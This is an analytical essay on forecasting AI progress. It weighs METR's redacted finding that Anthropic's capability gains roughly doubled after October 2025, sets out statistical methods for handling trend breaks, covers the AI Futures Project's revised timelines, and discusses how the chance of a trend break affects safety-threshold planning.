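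1 + gap / (13.6 × years since the breakpoint)

| Breakpoint | Latest model 5.8 points above the line | Latest model 1 point above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 months earlier | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months earlier | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 months earlier | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The middle column uses the gap for Mythos Preview. A forecaster could conclude from the same score that the rate had more than tripled or that it had risen by less than half.

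The last column uses the gap for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1 point above the same line. Anthropic wrote that this model was on the trend from before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have been an outlier, or the two models may not be comparable. Leaked information described Mythos as a new class of model, larger than Opus. If so, part of the jump came from the larger size, and Anthropic could repeat that gain only by making its models larger again. Later Mythos models would then follow a higher line parallel to the old one, as after a level shift, while Opus models stayed on the old line.

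Opus 4.7 was also released too early to rule out a faster rate. If the rate had doubled two months before its release, a typical model would have been only 2.3 points above the old line. With noise of about 2 points, a result 1 point above the line is almost as likely under the doubled rate as under the old one. Anthropic may also have used Mythos to help train Opus 4.7. If so, the smaller model might have fallen below the line without that help.

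The gap between the two classes lasted for at least one more release. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) converts AECI scores into 50% time horizons of 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7, 20 hours for Opus 4.8 and 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview. These figures restate the AECI scores in hours, so they are not independent evidence of a jump, and METR's tasks are too short to check them.

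### Estimates that kept rising

The estimated acceleration grew as more models came out, whereas it should have shrunk if Mythos Preview had been an isolated outlier. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 in September. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 in November.

These successive estimates don't show that the rate itself kept rising. They share most of their data, and METR's is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

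A single jump can also produce a high slope ratio for a while. Suppose progress continued at 13.6 points a year after October 2025, except for one permanent jump of 5.8 points halfway through the next twelve months. A separate line fitted to evenly spaced results from those twelve months would be 1.6 times as steep as the old line. With another year of results at the old rate, the ratio would fall to 1.2.

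Anthropic separately estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. In an August document, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

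The slope ratio doesn't measure research speed. If researchers work twice as fast but each further gain takes twice as much research, scores still rise at the old rate.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question, but readers can check only part of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw historical estimates of algorithmic efficiency and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

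In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

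Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

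Outsiders therefore have to treat METR's overall conclusion partly as expert testimony. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the finding. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the team had some internal disagreements.

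Bot Mutiny also reports a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was the 13.6 points a year in Anthropic's April trend, the new rate is about 26 points a year, with an interval of 20 to 38. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

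The interval excludes an unchanged rate, but it covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Drawing also on the secret evidence, METR judges that the rate has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

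The old rate is one source of uncertainty. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 17 points a year, the same 26 points would give a ratio of only 1.5. The estimated ratio for the 2024 acceleration also depended on the baseline, specifically on whether the old trend included the pause after GPT-4.

The tests may also distort the measured trend. They favour tasks that a computer can check, and more and more of the tests are close to their maximum scores. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* looked at AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. A constant gap between passing tests and doing useful work would not affect the slope ratio much, but a widening gap would make progress look faster than it is.

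uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's reasons why it might instead have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The answer depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models led thezvi to reject the idea of a single jump at Mythos, because several results in a row are now too high for one jump of that size to explain.

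Including unreleased models also makes it important to date every model the same way. Suppose a developer usually releases a model three months after training ends. If a researcher dates public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the unreleased ones appear on the chart three months early. At 13.6 points a year, this puts them 3.4 points above the trend. Because they are the newest models, the error looks like an acceleration.

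### Other developers and the public index

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later gain. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress.

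A simpler possibility is that the other developers sped up less. Anthropic may also have been catching up. Suppose its best model was 4 points behind the frontier in October 2025 and level with it a year later, while the frontier rose by 14 points. Anthropic would have gained 18 points, 1.3 times the frontier's gain, even if the frontier had not sped up. Anthropic took the public record from OpenAI with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so catching up could explain part of its acceleration.

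The public ECI showed no second bend up to Claude Fable 5. Epoch's bent line, fitted to records up to November 2025, predicted that model's score of 162.5 to within half a point. If the frontier had sped up by a factor of 1.4 in October 2025, the record would have been about 167 by then, or about 172 with a factor of 1.9. Both are far outside the bent line's typical error of 0.8 points.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide doubling that began in October 2025 and reached the public frontier within eight months. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which held none of the four earlier records after November. It also can't show a speedup that first became clear in the three unreleased models, because Anthropic finished training them after June.

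Other evidence fits a change in late 2025 but measures something narrower, such as TasteVal's break in experimental taste.

Revenue growth has also sped up, but that may be because Anthropic now earns a larger share of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

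Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold each year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Todd points out that the important question is whether Anthropic can keep up its growth rate once it earns most of the revenue.

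### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute may still account for much of the progress, but if its growth did not speed up, it can't explain the acceleration. This weakens the theory that Anthropic got ahead through an unsustainable burst of spending. However, the compute figures are not public, and METR's finding does not rule out other causes such as better ideas, more staff or better data.

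METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. What started the acceleration may therefore differ from what sustains it, which would make October 2025 a poor date from which to measure AI's effect on research.

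Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. Users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

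AI can make individual researchers much faster while speeding up the company only modestly. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at work that used to take half of a project's time, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant could at most double the project's speed unless it also shortened the wait.

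Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code merged per engineer at the company was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

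Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that AI coding tools more than double what an individual researcher achieves. As with the polls, that does not mean the whole company's research is twice as fast.

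For now, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### A step, a steady slope or a loop

The results so far are consistent with three main explanations. Anthropic may have made a one-time gain, or a few close together, and will return to its old rate of progress. It may instead have moved to a faster rate that will stay roughly constant. Or it may be in a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner.

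A loop does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because research also gets harder as researchers use up the easier improvements. Let C be the number of capability points gained from today and r today's rate of progress. Suppose research speed doubles with every A points, while the research needed for one more point doubles with every B points. Then:

rate = r × 2^(C/A − C/B)

If A is smaller than B, research speeds up faster than it gets harder, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the rate of progress stays constant even as AI contributes more. If A is larger, progress slows. So Anthropic's growing use of AI is not enough to establish the third reading.

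The table compares the predicted gains from October 2026 under each reading, assuming an old rate of 13.6 points a year and a current rate of 25.8. For the loop, the rate is also assumed to double with every 25.8 points gained, the amount gained in the past year.

| Reading | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, then the old rate | 3.4 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Steady faster slope | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.8 |
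| Loop | 7.1 | 15.8 | 44.0 |

Under these assumptions, the loop's formula reaches infinity after 17 months. No real process can do that, so some limit the formula ignores, such as the time experiments take, would have to slow it first. The model is useful for comparing the next few months, but not for dating an explosion in capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar extrapolation and gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

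METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. A loop could therefore still happen, but METR has little confidence in its assessment of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how close any of these limits is.

The writer Ramez Naam disputes the third reading in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), arguing that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. The public ECI supports his argument at least up to June, since a line with a constant slope since 2024 predicted the records well. METR's later evidence from unreleased models challenges the view that nothing has changed since 2024. It challenges Naam's argument less, because a single shift to a faster steady rate would also be consistent with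 his claim.

A faster but steady rate of improvement is currently the simplest description of Anthropic's results. A one-time jump at Mythos fits the later internal models poorly, and the evidence for a rate that is still rising is mostly secret or comes from comparing overlapping estimates.

### Results that would tell the readings apart

Forecasters should be able to distinguish the step from the steady slope first. After six months, in April 2027, their predictions differ by about 6 points, three times the 2-point noise used earlier. The slope and the loop differ by only 3 points then, so one unusually good model could mislead a forecaster, but by October 2027 the slope and the loop differ by 18 points.

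The estimated slope ratio should also change differently under each explanation. If Mythos was a single step of 5.8 points, a line fitted to all results since October 2025 should be only about 1.2 times as steep as the old one by October 2027. The ratio should stay near 1.9 with a steady faster slope, and rise to about 2.3 with the loop in the table. These predictions hold only if Anthropic keeps the breakpoint, the benchmarks and the rule for dating models fixed. It could make the test fairer by choosing all three before the new results arrive.

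Comparing models of the same class would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger size. If new Opus and Haiku models keep pulling further ahead of the earlier trends for their classes, a one-time move to larger models is unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison should account for whether Anthropic trained the new models on a larger model's output.

Results from other companies would show whether the change is confined to Anthropic. If Anthropic sped up because it was catching up, it should stop improving faster than other companies now that it has reached the frontier. If AI assistance is the main cause, other developers that use similarly capable models in their own research should speed up too, perhaps with a delay.

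A speedup in research should eventually also show up outside benchmark scores. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records avoid some of the AECI's weaknesses, but they may not show when models improved. Discoveries might surge because researchers apply existing models to more problems, and a better model might not produce published discoveries until months after its training ends.

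## How should a forecast change when a break is suspected?

Forecasters can't wait until late 2027 to learn whether Anthropic's progress jumped once, moved to a steady faster trend or entered a feedback loop. They need to forecast dates now, so they have to decide which past results to fit and how much weight to give each explanation.

### How much of the past to use

After a break, results from before it bias the estimated slope towards a rate that no longer applies. Results from after the break reflect the current rate, but there are few of them, so an estimate based on them alone is noisy. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all the data from before a break often makes forecasts worse, because the old data can reduce the error from noise by more than they add in bias.

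The trade is easiest to see in a random walk with drift, where the forecaster estimates the slope by averaging the gain from each model to the next. The expected squared error of that average is:

(share of old gains × change in the average gain)² + σ²/(number of gains)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table shows the typical error in the estimated rate, in points a year. It uses the earlier example, in which developers release six models a year, the old rate is 15 points a year and each gain has noise of 2 points.

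| Gains since the break | True new rate | Error, new gains only | Error, with 12 old gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| 12 | 20 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

Six months after a break, including the old results improves the estimate if the speedup was modest, but nearly doubles the error if the pace doubled. More generally, Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, when few results have come in since, and when the series was less noisy before the break than after.

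They also recommend a minimum window of two to three times the number of unknown parameters. A trend line has two parameters, a level and a slope, so the minimum is four to six results. The three unreleased Anthropic models would be too few by themselves.

The best window depends on the size and date of the break, and the forecaster usually knows neither. One solution is to hold back the latest results, forecast them from windows of several lengths, and keep the length that gave the most accurate forecasts. This can work well after a large, clear break, but a short series has few results to hold back. For smaller breaks, Pesaran and Timmermann expect better results from averaging the forecasts from all the windows, either equally or with more weight on windows whose past forecasts were more accurate. The newest results are in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so old data lose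 influence gradually and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a break date.

### Moving the line to the latest result

Suppose the trend line gives 162 for today and the newest model scores 167. A forecaster can add the 5-point gap to every future forecast and leave the slope alone. Economists call this an intercept correction. Clements and Hendry studied it in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996), alongside models that forecast only the change from one period to the next. One such model, a random walk with drift, starts from the latest result, so it has the correction built in.

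Raising the forecast line by 5 points is the right correction after a level shift. After an outlier, it makes every later forecast 5 points too high. After a slope change, it fixes today's forecast, but the line falls behind again as the series climbs.

Adding the latest model's gap from the trend line to every forecast also adds that model's noise. With independent noise of variance σ² around a known line, this correction doubles the expected squared error if nothing has changed, from σ² to 2σ². If the level has shifted by s, the uncorrected error is σ² + s², so the correction helps only when the shift is larger than σ, which is 2 points in this example. Averaging the gaps for the last three models lowers that threshold to 1.2 points, provided all three came out after the shift.

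*Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) compared these remedies with a more ambitious one, estimating the future effect of a break while it is still in progress. That is closer to what AI forecasters need if the slope has changed, but they would have to estimate from very few results how the break will develop.

### Two possible dates

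Window averaging and intercept corrections both produce a single forecast, which can be misleading when the forecaster has two distinct explanations in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier is at 167 on an index and the forecaster wants to know when it will reach 200. At the old slope of 15 points a year, the remaining 33 points take 2.2 years. If the slope has risen to 29, they take 1.1 years.

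Averaging the two slopes gives a date that neither explanation predicts. If the slopes are equally likely, their average is 22 points a year, and the index would pass 200 in exactly 18 months. To show how unlikely that date is, the table gives the times when the index would pass 200 if each slope is uncertain by 10% and results have 2 points of noise.

| Months from now | Slope of 15 | Slope of 29 | Even odds |
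|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 0% | 13% | 6% |
| 12 to 15 | 0% | 66% | 33% |
| 15 to 18 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 18 to 21 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 21 to 24 | 18% | 0% | 9% |
| 24 to 27 | 37% | 0% | 19% |
| 27 to 30 | 28% | 0% | 14% |
| 30 to 36 | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The last column peaks a little over a year away and again a little over two years away. The chance of reaching 200 within six weeks of the 18-month date is only about 3%. A forecast of 18 months would be too late for someone preparing for the fast case and too early for someone planning around the slow one.

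The median is also a poor summary, because a fairly small change in the odds can move it a long way. If a forecaster raises the probability of the faster slope from 40% to 60%, the median falls from 24 months to 15.

New results should change the weights on the two slopes. After six months, the slow line is at 174.5 and the fast one at 181.5. If the index then stands at 180, with 2 points of noise, the odds on the faster slope rise from even to about 33 to 1, and the forecast's later peak almost disappears. A forecaster who had used the average slope would have expected 178, been off by only 2 points, and barely changed the forecast.

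How the forecast should change also depends on whether the suspected break is a level shift or a slope change. The next table gives the months needed to reach targets at different distances, with distance measured before any jump.

| Distance to target | Old slope of 15 | 6-point jump, then 15 | Slope of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 33 points | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 points | 80 | 75 | 41 |

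The jump brings every target date forward by about five months. The slope change brings the nearest target forward by four months and the farthest by more than three years. So a forecaster who can't tell a jump from a steeper slope may still be able to give a useful date for the next target, but not for a distant one.

### Allowing for the next break

These dates assume that the slope will not change again before the index reaches its target. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, dropped that assumption. Their method estimates from past breaks how often breaks happen and how large they tend to be, then includes possible new ones in the forecast. Pesaran and colleagues found that it forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons.

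AI has a short history of breaks to learn from. The longest record is of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems and tentatively divided them into three eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, a slope change that more than tripled the growth rate. From late 2015, some companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute, which looks more like a level shift.

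Two changes in roughly seventy years of records average one every 35 years, which would imply a 6% chance of another break in the next 2.2 years. But both changes came after 2009. Counting only the twelve years to 2022, the average is one every six years, which would raise the chance to 31%. The researchers also chose the eras after looking at the data, and a break in compute need not produce one in capability. The record supports allowing for another break, but it doesn't give a precise probability.

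Another rule of thumb uses only the age of the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts the chance that the AI trend will end within two years at 22%, assuming that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution (a power law). The post expresses doubt that this assumption means much for AI. In the simplest version of the rule, a trend of age T has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within t years, which gives 22% for a seven-year-old trend. The chance is about 43% if the trend is dated from April 2024 instead, and about 65% if it is dated from October 2025. Under this rule, the newest and steepest trend is therefore the least likely to last.

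A further break could speed up or slow down the trend, but halving the slope delays the forecast date more than doubling it brings the date forward. Suppose the slope is 15 points a year and changes after one year, when the index is 18 points short of 200. The index would reach 200 seven months early if the slope doubled and 14 months late if it halved. If the two changes are equally likely, the forecast range widens in both directions and the average date moves later.

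The main argument for a downward break is that training compute cannot keep growing so fast. If the cost of the largest training run were $1 billion and tripled every year, it would exceed $2 trillion after seven years. Companies may reach physical limits before financial ones. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) lists electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and limited chip supply.

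The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much progress comes from compute. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the AI Futures Model, assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, with further gains from better methods. Suppose half of a 15-point annual gain comes from compute and the growth rate of compute then halves. The slope would fall to about 11 points a year, and a 33-point gain would take 2.9 years instead of 2.2. The slope would fall gradually if companies ran into limits one at a time. Faster research could offset the slowdown.

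### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superhuman. The project's later revisions to its forecasts are a well-documented example of forecasters responding to a suspected break.

The first large revision came in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to 一色, the representative dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In April 2026, the team moved its dates earlier, as Zvi noted in *AI #163*.

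In August, the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an "Automated Coder" would exist, which they define as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without pauses or government restrictions.

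| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Each forecaster ran the model in three ways, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and combined the results using weights they chose themselves. They then adjusted for what the model might be missing. Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so an error in his general outlook could have affected them all. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

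The speedup method shows how interpreting the same model differently can change the forecast date. The gain from AI is the speedup minus 1, so if AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain is 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speedup of 2, a required speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling of the gain every five months. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

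Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a much shorter doubling time. The reported speedup rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team treated Mythos Preview as if it had come out when the old AECI trend would have reached its score, which stretched the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, 3.5 months gives a forecast of November 2027, while two months gives late April. This adjustment in effect treated Mythos Preview as a jump ahead of an unchanged trend. If the slope had already changed, the adjustment would have made the forecast too slow.

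### What METR's finding changed

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest forecast revision of the year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

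The November post forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. SAR is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

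They extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 |

The first row doesn't assume any further speedup in progress, so most of the revision doesn't depend on a feedback loop. It does depend on the recent faster rate continuing for most of a year.

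For the last row, the team ran its existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. This weights explanations by how well they fit, but it relies on a part of the model that nobody had much reason to check. The runs it kept usually had AI matching a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

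The filter also treats 1.7 as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3. Suppose a model's forecasts of AI's contribution were normally distributed around 1.25, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and the measurement had a standard error of 0.35. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 1.4, which attributes most of the gap between 1.25 and 1.7 to measurement error.

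This calculation assumes the old model is right, but the surprise is also evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster gave the old model an 80% probability and an alternative 20%, and a speedup this large had a 30% chance under the alternative. If the speedup is real, the alternative's probability rises to 65%. The size of the revision therefore depends mostly on how much the forecaster trusts METR's measurement over the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

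The comparison with *AI 2027* also changed abruptly. In August, the team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. By November, it judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the difference arises because the August figure averaged many kinds of prediction, while the November one covered only how much AI speeds up progress.

### Too far, or too late?

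Zvi thinks the revision went in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their timelines months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster internal pace. He asks why anyone's timelines should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph.

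Forecasters probably should have updated somewhat earlier. In August, they could have given more weight to a change in slope instead of adjusting Mythos Preview's result back to the old trend. But some of METR's evidence did not exist yet, because Anthropic had not finished training its newest models. Company statements about internal progress also deserve less weight than an outside check, even a heavily redacted one.

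The three revisions of 2026 all moved the dates earlier. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run in one direction would suggest that they were updating too slowly. Three revisions are too few to show this, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

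Other critics doubt that the evidence can support such large changes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". The article adds that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, the consensus is that these risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that companies' internal data show much slower progress on real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that pattern holds, forecasts that convert benchmark gains into dates for automated research will be too early. But four months is a short period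 for estimating a trend, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. His evidence is a good reason to keep giving the slower trend substantial weight.

### Dates decades away

In the August forecasts, Halstead gave a 10% chance that no Automated Coder would exist by January 2050, and Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070. If these dates came only from extending a trend, a steeper slope would make them much earlier. For example, doubling the slope of a trend that runs from 2026 to a target in 2050 would bring the date forward to 2038.

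But these late dates come partly from doubts about the model. In the AI Futures Project's August post, Halstead cut the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% because the higher figure felt too confident. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Someone with such doubts could accept that Anthropic's scores are rising twice as fast and still give some probability to dates decades away.

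## How should risk estimates and safety thresholds respond?

A safety team needs to know how likely a dangerous capability is to arrive before the safeguards against it are ready. That depends on the early tail of the forecast, which covers the earliest possible arrival dates. A suspected break in the trend can make those dates many times more likely while barely changing the median.

### A small probability of a break

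Suppose models become dangerous when the earlier index reaches its target, 33 points above its current level, and safeguards will take 18 months to build. Models will become dangerous before the safeguards are ready if the index rises faster than 22 points a year (33/1.5). All the numbers are illustrative.

If the trend has not broken, the forecaster expects 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 3, and the chance of a slope above 22 is 1%. If it has broken, the forecaster expects 29 with a standard deviation of 5, and the chance is 92%. With a probability p of a break:

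risk = 0.92p + 0.01(1 − p)

| Probability of a break | Median time to the dangerous level | Chance that danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 months | 1% |
| 10% | 26 months | 10% |
| 30% | 24 months | 28% |
| 50% | 20 months | 46% |

Raising the probability of a break from zero to 10% makes the risk ten times as high. About nine-tenths of the resulting risk comes from the break, which the forecaster considers unlikely. But the median moves by less than a month, so a team that plans around it would see no reason to change anything.

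The risk also depends on how long the safeguards take. If the team could finish them in 12 months, danger would arrive before the safeguards only if the slope were above 33. That has a 21% chance of happening after a break and practically no chance without one. The overall risk therefore falls from 10% to 2% if the probability of a break is 10%, and from 46% to 11% if it is 50%. Speeding up the safeguards may be easier than finding out whether the trend has broken.

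Waiting for proof can undo that gain. In the earlier example, confirming a doubled rate took about six months even under favourable assumptions. A team that waits that long before starting a 12-month programme finishes after 18 months, and if a break has occurred, its chance of finishing too late rises back to 92%.

### Why uncertain parameters fatten the tail

The 1% estimate for an unbroken trend assumes that the forecaster knows the spread of possible slopes. Forecasters usually have to estimate that spread from a short record, which raises the forecast probability of extreme outcomes, as it did in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts.

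Suppose the noise in a result is normal, and the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that its standard deviation is 2 points and a 10% chance that it is 6. The chance of a result at least 8 points above the trend line is then 0.9%, nearly all of it from the case where the standard deviation is 6. A single normal distribution with the same overall variance gives 0.14%. With only two possible standard deviations, the tail eventually becomes thin again, but the Student t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation of any size, has a tail that stays fat however far out it goes.

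Suppose the forecaster in the example estimated the standard deviation of 3 from five yearly changes. The chance that the unbroken slope exceeds 22 then rises from 1% to 4%, and the chance that it exceeds 29 rises from about 1.5 in a million to 0.5%.

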